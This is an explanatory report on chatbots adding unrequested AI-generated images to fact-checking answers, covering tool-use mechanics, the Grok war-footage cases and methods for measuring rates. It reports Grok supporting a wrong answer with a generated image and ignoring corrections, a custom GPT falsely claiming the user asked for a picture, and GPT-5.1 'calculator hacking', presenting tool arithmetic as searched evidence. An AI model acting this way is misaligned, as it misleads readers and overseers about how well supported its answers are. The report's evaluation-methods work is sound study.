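# Unrequested AI-generated images in fact-checking answers

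## How a fact-checking assistant comes to have an image generator

ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and their rivals are general assistants that each answer questions, search the web, write code and make pictures. Many people also use them to check whether a claim, a photograph or a video is true. The reply, called a verification answer, sometimes includes an AI-generated picture that nobody asked for. In the best-known case, from March 2026, X's chatbot Grok answered a request to verify war footage with a synthetic image of destruction.

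The image generator is available during a fact check because the assistant also serves people who want posters and birthday cards. Whether the assistant uses it depends largely on the model.

### How good the answers are

For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. They took 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral ("did this happen?") and the other assumed the falsehood was true ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put all 30 questions to the six most used chatbots in the US, each with web access. An answer counted as a debunk only if it opened with an accurate yes or no (or challenged the premise), accurately analysed the premise or the sourcing at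 some point, and reached the right conclusion. About three-quarters of the answers met this standard. On a looser measure, whether the answer challenged the falsehood at all, the chatbots failed less often than the first page of ordinary search results. Google objected that such queries are rare in normal use and that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, had less encouraging results. From February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutrally worded question just before publishing a fact check. In five months they logged 39 major errors, most of them about pictures and video. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model mistook an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window for a real one. ChatGPT also mistook a video game clip for footage of Israel's missile defences. Another Gemini model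 dismissed real footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated. Full Fact did not publish the number of questions it asked, so the error rate cannot be calculated. OpenAI and Google also disputed the set-up. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used the developer interface rather than the consumer product, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims.

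The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the tests asked different kinds of questions. NPR asked about narratives that NewsGuard had already documented, some of them months old. Full Fact asked mostly about pictures and clips, before publishing its own articles on them. Once the articles were out, several of the wrong answers became correct, often with a citation to Full Fact. NPR also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often where reliable sources are sparse. An assistant is therefore probably least reliable on new footage from a war or a disaster, in the hours before anyone has checked it. Neither test scored pictures in the replies.

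### One reply, step by step

One clip in Full Fact's trial showed a fire near Glasgow Central Station that people were passing off as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. Suppose a user posts the clip and asks an assistant whether it shows Tel Aviv.

Before the question arrives, the model has already received a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company writes for its assistant and that users normally do not see. xAI, the company behind Grok, publishes prompts for its chat assistant and for the bot that replies on X. An older copy of the Grok 4 prompt, from the GitHub user simonw (2025), includes instructions to look for sources representing all parties when a controversial question requires a search. It also contains this rule: "If it seems like the user wants an image generated, ask for confirmation". Read literally, the rule does not apply to someone asking where a fire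 was.

A commenter under that copy noticed that it lacked the other part of the text, the tool definitions. A tool is a function, such as a web search, that surrounding software can run for the model. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, a tool definition includes the function's name, a description of when and how to use it, and a schema for its inputs. A weather tool might take a city and a unit of temperature. The software inserts these definitions into the system message, in a syntax the model knows from training. The template in Anthropic's *Implement tool use* begins by telling the model that it has tools "you can use to answer the user's question". Formatting rules and the definitions come next, followed by the developer's own system prompt.

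A web search and an image generator look much alike in an assistant's list of tools. Each has a name and a short description, and each can take text as input. But a search returns material from outside the model, while a generator returns a picture made from the words the model sent.

Then the model starts to produce its reply, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, set the situation out formally. At step $t$ the model has a history $h_t$, which holds everything so far, and selects an action $a_t$ from the set

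$$\mathcal{A} = \mathcal{A}_{gen} \cup \mathcal{A}_{tool}$$

Actions in $\mathcal{A}_{gen}$ are ordinary tokens, used for reasoning or for the answer. Actions in $\mathcal{A}_{tool}$ are tool calls, which are structured outputs consisting of a function's name and its arguments. A model's tool-selection policy is its learned tendency to call a given tool, or none, in a given context. Saying that a model "chooses" or "decides" to call a tool refers only to this tendency.

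By default, the model decides whether to call a tool. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, Claude calls a tool when the request matches the tool's description and the answer is not already in the conversation. A light instruction in the system prompt to use the tools to investigate before responding makes calls more frequent, and an order to always call a tool first has a stronger effect. The developer can also force a call or prevent calls altogether.

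The obvious first step in checking the Glasgow clip is a search. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". It requests the search, other software runs it, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model then chooses again with that result available. It can search again, write the answer or, if the image generator is on its list of tools, call that.

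xAI's *Image Generation Tool* documents a sequence of this kind. In the example a user asks Grok to find out who won the last football World Cup and then to make a celebratory poster for the team. Grok searches, answers the factual question with citations, and writes an image prompt from what it has learned. The user in the example did want a poster. But had the question been only who won, with the same tools enabled, the generator would still have been available, and it would still have been up to the model whether to call it.

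The record of such a reply lists the search call, the written message and the image call separately, in the order they ran, and includes the prompt Grok wrote for the image. A developer can therefore see which part of the reply came from a search and which from a generator. The person who asked receives a finished message with a picture in it, and the app's designers decide whether anything marks the picture as synthetic.

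### Separate generators and built-in ones

In the xAI example, the language model and the image model are separate systems. Grok writes a prompt, and xAI's image model, Grok Imagine, turns it into a picture. OpenAI has a similar arrangement, and its *Image generation* shows developers how to have a general model such as GPT-6.2 Astra handle the conversation, with one of the company's GPT Image models attached as a tool. On the tool's reference page, also titled *Image generation*, OpenAI states that the general model "can decide when and how to generate images" and automatically revises the user's prompt before the image model gets it.

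In Google's Nano Banana models, by contrast, the model that handles the conversation also produces the picture. Google's *Nano Banana image generation* explains that the name refers to Gemini's native image generation. The model can mix text and images in a single turn, such as a blog post with its illustrations. According to Google's *Generate & edit images using Gemini Nano Banana*, this used to require combining several models.

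The difference matters to anyone who wants to count or block unrequested images. With a separate generator, every image requires a tool call, which software can log or refuse to run. With a native model there may be no call to intercept, so one has to look for image data in the output. In Zeng and colleagues' notation, image generation then falls under $\mathcal{A}_{gen}$ instead of $\mathcal{A}_{tool}$. Findings about needless tool calls therefore apply most directly to assistants built like Grok and ChatGPT, and only by analogy to native models.

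### Which pictures count as unrequested

An unrequested image is a picture the assistant generates although the user neither asked for one nor set a task that needs one. Four replies about the Glasgow fire show where the line runs:

- A user wants an illustration of a burning building for a newsletter, and the assistant makes one. The user asked for this picture.
- A user wants to know where the fire was in relation to the station, and the assistant draws a map. Nobody used the word "map", but the task implies one, so this image does not count as unrequested either.
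- A user asks whether the clip shows Tel Aviv. The assistant answers that it shows Glasgow and adds a cartoon fire engine. The picture is unrequested, and it is decoration.
- A user asks the same question and gets the same answer, but below it is a photorealistic street with a building in flames. This picture is unrequested too, and it sits where a reader would look for evidence.

The cartoon and the photorealistic street differ in style and in what a reader is likely to take them for, but the model may have called the same tool in the same way both times. It therefore makes sense to classify images by what the reader sees rather than by the model's "intentions". An image can still do harm when the task implied it. A generated map can put the fire on the wrong side of the station, and an existing map would usually serve the user better.

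Both unrequested pictures are examples of tool overuse, which Zeng and colleagues define as calling a tool when the model's own knowledge is enough for a correct answer, or when the call adds no information. They studied mathematics problems and questions for which every available tool was irrelevant, not fact checks with pictures, but the second half of the definition still applies. An image generator that works from a written prompt cannot add any true information about the fire that the model did not already have. The details it adds, such as the number of storeys, the colour of the smoke and the people on the pavement, are invented.

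### Generated and retrieved images

A retrieved image is an existing picture that the assistant finds and shows to the user. It may well be the wrong one. In Full Fact's trial, for example, Grok identified a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia as a fire in Tel Aviv. A reader can discover that mistake by tracing where and when the video was filmed, but can't check a generated image this way because it has no original.

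Current tools blur the distinction between photographs and generated images in two ways. First, some can edit existing images. By default, xAI's tool lets the model alter any image already in the conversation, including one the user attached. A person who submits a photograph for checking could in principle get back an altered version, which is a generated image however much of the original survives. Second, some can generate images based on search results. One of Google's sample prompts has the model look up accurate images of a quetzal, a Central American bird, and then make a wallpaper of it. Even if the plumage is right in every detail, the result is not a photograph of a real bird. That is fine for a wallpaper, but a reader checking whether a missile hit a building needs the photographs the search found.

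### What a verification answer owes its reader

Full Fact advises people checking a claim to find and compare credible primary sources, and the experts NPR interviewed also stress going back to primary sources. An answer can help by naming its sources, giving dates and places, and stating how sure anyone can be. When NPR and NewsGuard asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT's answer included the useful caveat that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited petition data.

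Readers need to be able to check these details because an assistant can make them up. ChatGPT matched the Glasgow clip to footage that an Israeli outlet had supposedly posted on October 26, 2024, and named a street in Tel Aviv. Citations can be unreliable too. According to NPR, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI overviews, the summaries above its search results.

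Where an answer expresses doubt also matters. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally, Meta AI repeated a false story, attributed it to a French magazine that had never run it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Wack told NPR that such caveats are better than none but doubted that they excuse much when a reader has to scroll through the disinformation to reach them. A photorealistic picture makes this harder because it has no text to qualify what it shows. It also has no source, date or place of its own, so a caption can truthfully add only that a model made it. Google puts a watermark called SynthID into every image its Nano Banana models generate, but the watermark is meant for software to detect and is invisible to the eye.

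## Reported cases from Grok and ChatGPT

The US and Israel began striking Iran on February 28, 2026, and within days X was full of war footage, much of it fake. *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*, an article by Ireland's public broadcaster RTÉ, reports that users saw AI-generated videos, fabricated satellite images, and clips from earlier wars and video games. Many people asked Grok what was real, and its replies were public. RTÉ's data show 1.8 million mentions of Grok on the first day of the war, compared with a daily average of 1.27 million. On March 5, X's owner, Elon Musk, told people to use Grok to "fact check and ask questions about any post".

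### The exchange between Tal Hagin and Grok

Tal Hagin is an Israel-based analyst of open-source intelligence, the practice of working out what happened from public material such as videos and maps. Tuquero (2026), in *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation*, a guide from the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, writes that he collects misinformation and posts his findings on X every day.

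WIRED reported Hagin's exchange with Grok around March 10. Hagin asked Grok to verify a post about missiles striking Tel Aviv. Grok got the place and date of the footage wrong, then supported its answer with an AI-generated image.

So the image followed a mistake and reinforced it. In that respect, it was much more like the photorealistic burning street in the Glasgow example than the cartoon fire engine. If Grok's own generator made the image, it was not independent evidence for the answer.

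RTÉ's article, also from March 10, covers the subject in one sentence, reporting that open-source intelligence experts had pointed to instances where Grok "produced AI-generated images of destruction". RTÉ does not name the experts or say how many images they found. Hagin may well be one of them, in which case the two reports are partly based on the same exchange.

### Grok's other mistakes in the same weeks

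Grok's misidentification of war footage is much better documented than its use of images. On March 8, an account posted footage of the Glasgow station fire and claimed it showed Tel Aviv. Grok's reply, which has since disappeared, agreed and described the scene as consistent with debris from Iranian missiles. Grok later described the clip as a 2024 residential fire in Tel Aviv. Full Fact recorded the same basic error in its own trial.

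Grok did not always accept corrections. After Israeli strikes on Tehran, it said that a real video of fire running along the city's drainage canals showed a 2017 wildfire in Los Angeles. Users added a correcting note and supplied footage of the 2017 fire for comparison. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, told Grok to revise its answer based on the note. Grok repeated the claim and said it had checked the sources again.

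Grok also gave conflicting wrong answers about the strike on a girls' school in Minab that killed at least 160 people. The Catalan broadcaster 3Cat, cited by RTÉ, found that Grok had said footage of the aftermath was from Kabul in 2021. Fact-checkers at Factnameh found that Grok had said videos from the site were from Peshawar in 2014 and a photograph of the victims' graves was from Jakarta (*Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War Content*).

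None of the examples in Factnameh's review includes an image that Grok generated. This suggests that Grok's wrong answers about the war usually contained only text, but the evidence is weak because Factnameh was collecting misidentified footage and had no particular reason to note what else was in a reply.

### What the reports leave open

WIRED and RTÉ leave four questions about the Grok images unanswered, and two of them affect whether Hagin's case is an example of the behaviour.

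The full thread and its wording matter because a request only to verify a post does not call for a picture. If Hagin had at some point asked Grok to show him proof, a picture would have been part of the task.

It is also unclear where the image came from. Grok may have called its image generator, or it may have found someone else's fake on X and passed it on. Both were possible that month. *Incident 1406* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, collects press coverage of fakes about the war. In one of the articles, the British newspaper The i Paper reported that X was breaking its own rules by letting users create AI pictures of real warzones. If so, those rules would not necessarily have stopped Grok from making one. In another, The New York Times described a large number of fake videos and images in the first weeks of the war, so a search of X could easily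 have turned one up.

RTÉ's word "produced" suggests that Grok generated the images itself, which is also the more natural reading of the Hagin case. But a reporter could use the same word for an existing picture that Grok posted. If Grok retrieved a fake image, switching off its image generator would have made no difference. Grok's tool-call log, which readers on X do not see, would show whether it generated or retrieved the images.

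It is also unclear whether anything marked the picture as AI-generated. In the first days of the war, X announced that anyone who posted AI-generated conflict videos without disclosing it would lose access to its creator payments for 90 days. That rule concerned videos from paid creators, and the reports do not establish what standard, if any, X applied to Grok's pictures.

Lastly, the company has not explained the war images. X did not respond when RTÉ asked about Grok's fact-checking. Mother Jones (2026), which reported that Grok was mistaking AI-generated content for real footage, received only links to recent posts by X's safety team. xAI has sometimes been more forthcoming. When Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated answers in May 2025, the company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Outsiders could at least test that kind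 of explanation against the published prompt.

### Complaints about ChatGPT and Gemini

ChatGPT users were complaining about unrequested images at least two years earlier. In *Image generated without a prompt*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user describes asking a custom GPT a business question. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up with its own instructions. It answered the question, but when the user came back five minutes later, the reply also contained an image of a surreal landscape, with a river of musical notes and a cat playing a piano. The text beside it read "Here is the surreal landscape image you requested".

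A second user had seen something similar after asking for a summary of OpenAI's blog posts about the GPT Store launch, which dates the thread to about January 2024. This user had stopped the behaviour by adding "do not generate an image" to the instructions, and had since checked for it routinely.

In a 2026 reply to *Suggestion for ChatGPT enhancement and AI enhancement responses*, a thread mostly about limits on the free plan, a user reports that ChatGPT calls the image tool unasked in both technical projects and ordinary chats. The user says this happens dozens of times a day, and close to a hundred times on the worst days. Explicitly telling ChatGPT to answer only in text does not reliably prevent the next attempt, according to the user. Most attempts fail before an image appears, and the user describes the text that follows as "noticeably weaker".

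If this description is accurate, most of these events were failed tool calls rather than unrequested images, because no image arrived. Counting images in finished replies would miss these failures, even though the user may have received a worse answer each time. The failures would appear in a log of tool calls.

A novelist reports a similar problem with Gemini in *Issue with unwanted image generation triggering (Nano Banana) during prompt engineering*. The novelist uses Gemini to work out detailed prompts for illustrations, which they then run elsewhere. They had agreed on a trigger phrase with Gemini and told it not to make images until they used the phrase, but it made them as soon as they described a scene in detail. The images also filled up the conversation, so Gemini lost track of the earlier discussion sooner. This case is easier to understand than the business question because a long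 description of a scene looks very much like a request for an image. However, the images still count as unrequested because the novelist had ruled out that interpretation in advance.

These accounts are all unverified. Other forum members asked the user who started the 2024 thread to share the conversation so they could look for a cause, but ChatGPT did not yet support sharing conversations that contained images. The sample is also self-selected, since users who never receive unrequested images have no reason to post about them on a support forum.

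None of the complaints is about a fact check, either. The closest involves a request for a summary, where the user wanted an accurate account of some documents. The pictures were also a different kind of problem from Grok's, because nobody would take a cat at a piano as evidence about a business question. The false statement that the user had requested the picture was arguably more misleading than the picture itself.

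### "Restored" photographs that never existed

In June 2026 an X user, Kris Kashtanova, found that ChatGPT produced strange pictures when asked to restore a photograph that hadn't been attached. Other users tried the prompt and posted their own results, some of them frightening.

Android Authority's *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel* reports mixed results from asking the two assistants to restore missing or blank images. When there was no attachment, ChatGPT kept correctly saying so, even when the writer insisted that there was one. Given a blank white image, however, it "restored" scenes that had never been there. Gemini correctly returned the blank image unchanged, but when there was no attachment it invented pictures, one of them so disturbing that the site decided not to publish it.

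The user requested these images. According to Android Authority, the prompt included an explicit instruction to create one and the words "no questions", which discouraged the obvious response of asking for the missing photograph. The assistant failed by generating an image when it had no photograph to restore.

A rule that an assistant may generate images only on request would have stopped the picture in Hagin's thread, if Grok made it, but not the fake restorations. To prevent those, the assistant has to check that there is something to restore. The same problem can arise in fact-checking. Someone trying to identify a building in a blurred photograph might ask for a sharper version. If the blur had destroyed the lettering on a shop sign, the generator would have to make up new lettering, and the user might then search for a shop that does not exist.

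### What case reports can establish

One genuine case is enough to show that a chatbot can produce an unrequested image. The forum threads are individually weak evidence, but they describe much the same thing two years apart and in products from two companies, so it would be surprising if all of them were mistaken. In these reports, the image can be irrelevant to the answer or appear despite an instruction not to generate one, and the accompanying text can wrongly claim that the user wanted it. For fact-checking answers in which the image appears to support the conclusion, the evidence is limited to Hagin's exchange and RTÉ's sentence, and there is doubt about where the images came from.

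Case reports can't show how often any of this happens. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reviews the 109 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between February and April 2026. He calls the records a snapshot of what has been publicly reported, which is always a fraction of what occurs. Many of the new entries concerned older events that he had found by searching news sources in Southeastern Europe and the Balkans, so the number of incidents in the database depends partly on where its editors have looked.

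Reports of unrequested images are also biased because somebody has to notice the picture. A surreal landscape under a business answer is easier to spot than a plausible photograph of a damaged street, and Hagin told PolitiFact that fabrications are becoming harder even for seasoned experts to identify. The pictures most likely to deceive readers are therefore the least likely to be reported. A few known examples from a period when users mentioned Grok more than a million times a day are consistent with either a very rare fault or a fairly common one. Estimating the rate would require a sample of ordinary conversations.

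These reports also don't show the cause. When Android Authority's writer challenged ChatGPT about the blank image, it replied that it should have pointed out that there was nothing to recover. That is true, but a model's explanation of its earlier output is also generated text and may not match what produced the picture.

A related fault in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, shows how hard such faults are to diagnose from outside. In *Codex Image Generation Becomes "Infographic Locked" After a Render Error*, theriver reports on behalf of a studio that asked for paintings and character sheets but kept getting infographics on unrelated subjects. In one series of 22 tarot cards, the trouble began around the seventeenth. Starting a new chat helped for a while, which suggests that something in the earlier conversation caused the trouble. But a second user with the same problem thought that restarting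 the computer had fixed it, and a third could not reproduce it.

The third user suggested running the same prompt in a fresh thread and a long one, and changing the model settings after the fault appeared. These tests might show whether the fault came from the image model, the way the general model called it, or the accumulated conversation. Because the fault was intermittent, each comparison would need many runs.

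## Estimating the rate from real conversations

The unrequested-image rate is the share of replies that contain an unrequested image, among replies of a stated kind:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{replies of that kind with an unrequested image}}{\text{all replies of that kind}}$$

Anyone quoting a rate has to state the kind, because the same handful of pictures can produce very different figures.

### How the denominator changes the rate

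Grok's replies on X are public, so researchers can sort them by what the user wanted. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) classified 41,735 English-language exchanges from August to November 2025 and found fact-checking in 21.7% of them. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found it in 17.8% of 169,137 exchanges in many languages from the spring of 2025. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) sampled fact-checking requests from January and February 2026 and found that only 5% of the answered requests asked whether an image or video was authentic.

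Suppose Grok writes a million replies. About 200,000 are verification answers, and about 10,000 of those are about whether a picture or clip is authentic. Suppose also that 100 of those 10,000 contain an unrequested image, and that no other replies do.

| Denominator | Replies | Unrequested-image rate |
|---|---|---|
| All replies | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| Verification answers | 200,000 | 0.05% |
| Verification answers about images or video | 10,000 | 1% |

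The company could truthfully report a rate of one in 10,000 while a fact-checker truthfully reports one in 100, which is the figure someone checking war footage needs.

The 5% share is probably too low for a period like March 2026. Wack and Warren searched for phrases such as "is this true" and "fact-check this", but not "is this real", which people may be more likely to ask about a picture. Their sample also ends on February 28, the day the strikes on Iran began.

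What counts as a request to verify something is also debatable. Users sometimes tag Grok with "is this true?" to mock the person they are replying to, and a language model that Wack and Warren used for coding classed 24.4% of the queries as rhetorical or as containing no question. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) found that fact-checking requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with Grok and a second chatbot, Perplexity, a much lower share than the other two groups found. For a fixed number of unrequested images in verification answers, using 7.6% instead of 21.7% would nearly triple the rate.

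### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Conversations with ChatGPT are private, so OpenAI is in the best position to measure the rate there. In June 2026 it published a method called deployment simulation, which estimates how often a new model will misbehave before the public gets it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

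1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, have a grader (a language model with fixed instructions) label the replies. The share it flags is the forecast.
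5. If the company releases the model, run the same graders on real conversations with it and compare the results.

The rate $r_c(X \to Y)$ is how often a new model $X$ shows misbehaviour $c$ when it answers messages from conversations with an old model $Y$. It is a forecast of $r_c(X)$, the rate after $X$ is released.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, ranging from sexual content to inventing the results of tool calls. None covers unrequested images, but the paper describes the technique as applicable to any property of a deployed model. A grader for unrequested images would have to decide whether the user had asked for a picture or set a task that needed one. Software could find the images by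 searching for calls to the image generator.

Most forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the real rate, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. In 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall. OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, were right in 7 of the 13.

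For GPT-5.4, simply assuming that each rate would stay where it had been under GPT-5.2 gave forecasts that were, on average, no worse than the simulation's by the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. Many of the rates had hardly moved, which favours that assumption. In the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's forecast was closer in eight. A sudden increase in unrequested images after a model update would be a large change, so the simulation should have an advantage there.

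Another advantage is that replayed conversations don't look like tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell evaluations from ordinary use, it classed about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of material from conventional tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it normally would, and a hand-written fact check is fairly easy to recognise as a test.

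The researchers left out conversations with file attachments because their software could not yet handle them, so the sample excludes people who upload a picture to ChatGPT and ask whether it is real. The remaining conversations are mostly useful for studying checks of typed claims and links, and a forecast based on them could badly misjudge the rate for image checks. The sample also leaves out business accounts, developers' own applications and anyone who has not let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models.

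### Calculator hacking

Of the 20 categories, "calculator hacking" is the most similar to the unrequested image. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had performed a search. For example, if a user asked for the total of three invoices, the model might add them with the browser tool and present the result as something it had looked up. Like a generated image in a fact check, the tool call makes the answer look better supported than it is, because it adds no outside evidence.

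OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, lists the fault as a deceptive behaviour called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The fault first appeared with GPT-5.1. When Williams and colleagues later simulated GPT-5.1's release, their automated audit detected it, so the method would have warned OpenAI. This is only one success, and the fault was fairly common and already known to the researchers.

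OpenAI classes calculator hacking as reward hacking, in which a model learns behaviour that scores well in training but that its developers did not want. If so, the fault comes from training rather than chance. An outcome-only reward, which scores just the final answer, is a different problem because it only fails to discourage needless calls.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was also for calculator hacking. Under GPT-5.2, the real rate was 11.0 per 100,000 turns, where a turn is one reply from the assistant. The simulation predicted a fall to 1.7, but the rate rose to 35.2. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while assuming no change would have been too low by a factor of about three.

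To find out why, the researchers tested two possible causes. The first was that people might have used GPT-5.4 differently from GPT-5.2, making the old conversations a poor guide. They had GPT-5.4 answer messages from both sets of conversations in the same simulated environment, and the difference was fairly small. The second was that the environment was unrealistic. They replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the results with what it had really done, and these gaps were much larger. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was the software they used to generate the replies, which differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since changed it.

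An image generator could cause the same problem. If the simulated assistant had no generator, or one with a different description, a forecast of zero would be very weak evidence that the real rate is low. A sensible precaution is to replay the current model on its own conversations first and check whether the simulation reproduces the known rate.

Search is harder to reproduce than image generation. Researchers can count calls to an image generator without producing the images, but a replayed fact check needs search results, and those change over time. As in Full Fact's trial, a debunking may have appeared since the original conversation, so a model given a March question in June may behave differently from one that answered it in March.

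OpenAI has made progress on this with coding agents by having another language model simulate the tools. The simulator could consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A judge model then compared a real session with a simulated one and had to identify the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all this material, up from 11.6% when it had none. Saving the original search results would help with fact checks in the same way, as long as the new model ran similar searches.

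### How many replies a count needs

If the true rate is $p$ and replies are independent of one another, the chance of finding no unrequested images in $n$ replies is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If a team reads 3,000 verification answers and finds no unrequested images, the highest rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. That is 100 per 100,000, almost three times the real rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. If unrequested images were only as common as calculator hacking, the team would have about a one in three chance of finding none in 3,000 answers.

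| True rate per 100,000 replies | Replies needed for a 95% chance of at least one case | Replies needed for about 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 35.2 (calculator hacking, real rate) | 8,500 | 284,000 |
| 1.7 (calculator hacking, forecast) | 176,000 | 5.9 million |

The last column matters for estimating the rate, not just for confirming that the fault exists. Finding one case in 8,500 replies is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.3 to 66 per 100,000 replies. With 100 cases, the margin of error shrinks to about 20% either way.

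These numbers include only answers about whether images or video are authentic. If only 5% of fact checks are of this kind, a team would have to go through about 170,000 fact checks to find 8,500 of them.

OpenAI says it can't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. For new kinds of misbehaviour, the threshold is higher, at about 0.003%, or one in 35,000. That figure comes from a sample of about 700,000 conversations and assumes that the audit will detect anything that occurs at least ten times.

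The arithmetic also assumes that replies are independent, which may not be true of real conversations. One ChatGPT user in the forum threads reported unwanted image calls dozens of times a day, while other users may never have had one. If a few accounts produce most of the cases, the average rate matches almost nobody's experience, and a sample with many replies from few users could be badly misleading. On X, a viral clip can prompt many people to ask Grok the same question and get similar results.

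Rates can also change over time, so a count from one week may not hold a month later. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, although updates to system prompts may explain part of this.

### Public chats as a substitute for private ones

Outsiders can replay conversations too, if someone publishes them. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their anonymised chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 of these conversations, had five OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in each, and compared the results with real rates from ChatGPT.

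Estimates from the old chats were more accurate than one might expect. About 95% were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, and most were much closer. Using three of the same models, Williams and colleagues put the average error at a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent conversations.

The results were mixed for faults involving tools. WildChat conversations elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one. But across the six categories most closely connected with tools and multi-step work, including calculator hacking, the estimation errors were about 37 times as large as in the rest. Sheahan and Carroll point out that WildChat contains few conversations of that sort. About two-thirds of their sample had at most two user messages. An unrequested image is also a tool fault, at least in assistants with a separate image generator,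 so an estimate from WildChat could be far off.

Unrequested images are in one respect easier for outsiders to study than many other faults. Graders inside OpenAI can read a model's private reasoning, which helps them recognise dishonesty, but outside auditors usually can't. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from their grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The increase should be even smaller for images, because a grader can see the picture or the tool call without reading the reasoning.

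A bigger obstacle is that conversations from 2023 contain no questions about the war footage of 2026. An auditor could instead start with fact-checking requests from X and send them to several companies' models, each with the same search tool and image generator. Sheahan and Carroll showed that such a comparison is practical by running 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies. If unrequested images were as common as calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, 10,000 replies would contain three or four cases. The results would describe the models with the auditor's tools and system prompt, which may differ from those in the finished apps. Measuring the effect of the image generator itself would require paired tests with and without it.

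### Counting Grok's public replies

Estimating the rate for Grok doesn't require replaying conversations. Renault, Mosleh and Rand collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity on X from February to September 2025. The total varies between versions of the paper. Indicator, a subscription news site, reported almost 1.4 million, and Wack and Warren cite 1,555,275.

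The requests were mainly about politics, economics and current events. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. To test accuracy, Renault and colleagues compared the chatbots' ratings of 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the humans 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. The version of the study that Wack and Warren cite used 188 posts and found a much smaller gap, with 57.9% agreement for Grok and 59.3% among the humans. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, reading a chatbot's fact check changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact checks have in other studies.

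These results cover the requests, the verdicts and their effects on readers, but not pictures in the replies. Other studies of Grok are closely related but don't give a rate for unrequested images. Bobek and colleagues labelled each request with a single purpose, and one of the labels was image generation, which counts pictures people asked for. An unrequested image would appear in a reply to a request labelled "verification", so the next step would be to check those replies for pictures. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) draws on another large sample, about 130,000 posts from the June 2025 war, and reports inaccurate and conflicting verifications.

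Wack and Warren's data could be used to estimate the rate fairly quickly. They recorded the text and identification number of each reply they recovered, and coded whether the dispute was about the authenticity of an image or video. Someone could look up the replies that are still online and see which have pictures attached. If none of the 30,390 answers in their final sample had pictures, the rate among verification answers would be below about 0.01%. For the 1,500 or so answers about images and video, finding none would only show that the rate was below about 0.2%.

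Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected 2,039,067 public conversations between February 19 and March 27, 2026, a period that includes Tal Hagin's exchange with Grok. They used data attached to each post to distinguish Grok's images from those users had uploaded. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of the conversations, or about 2.5%.

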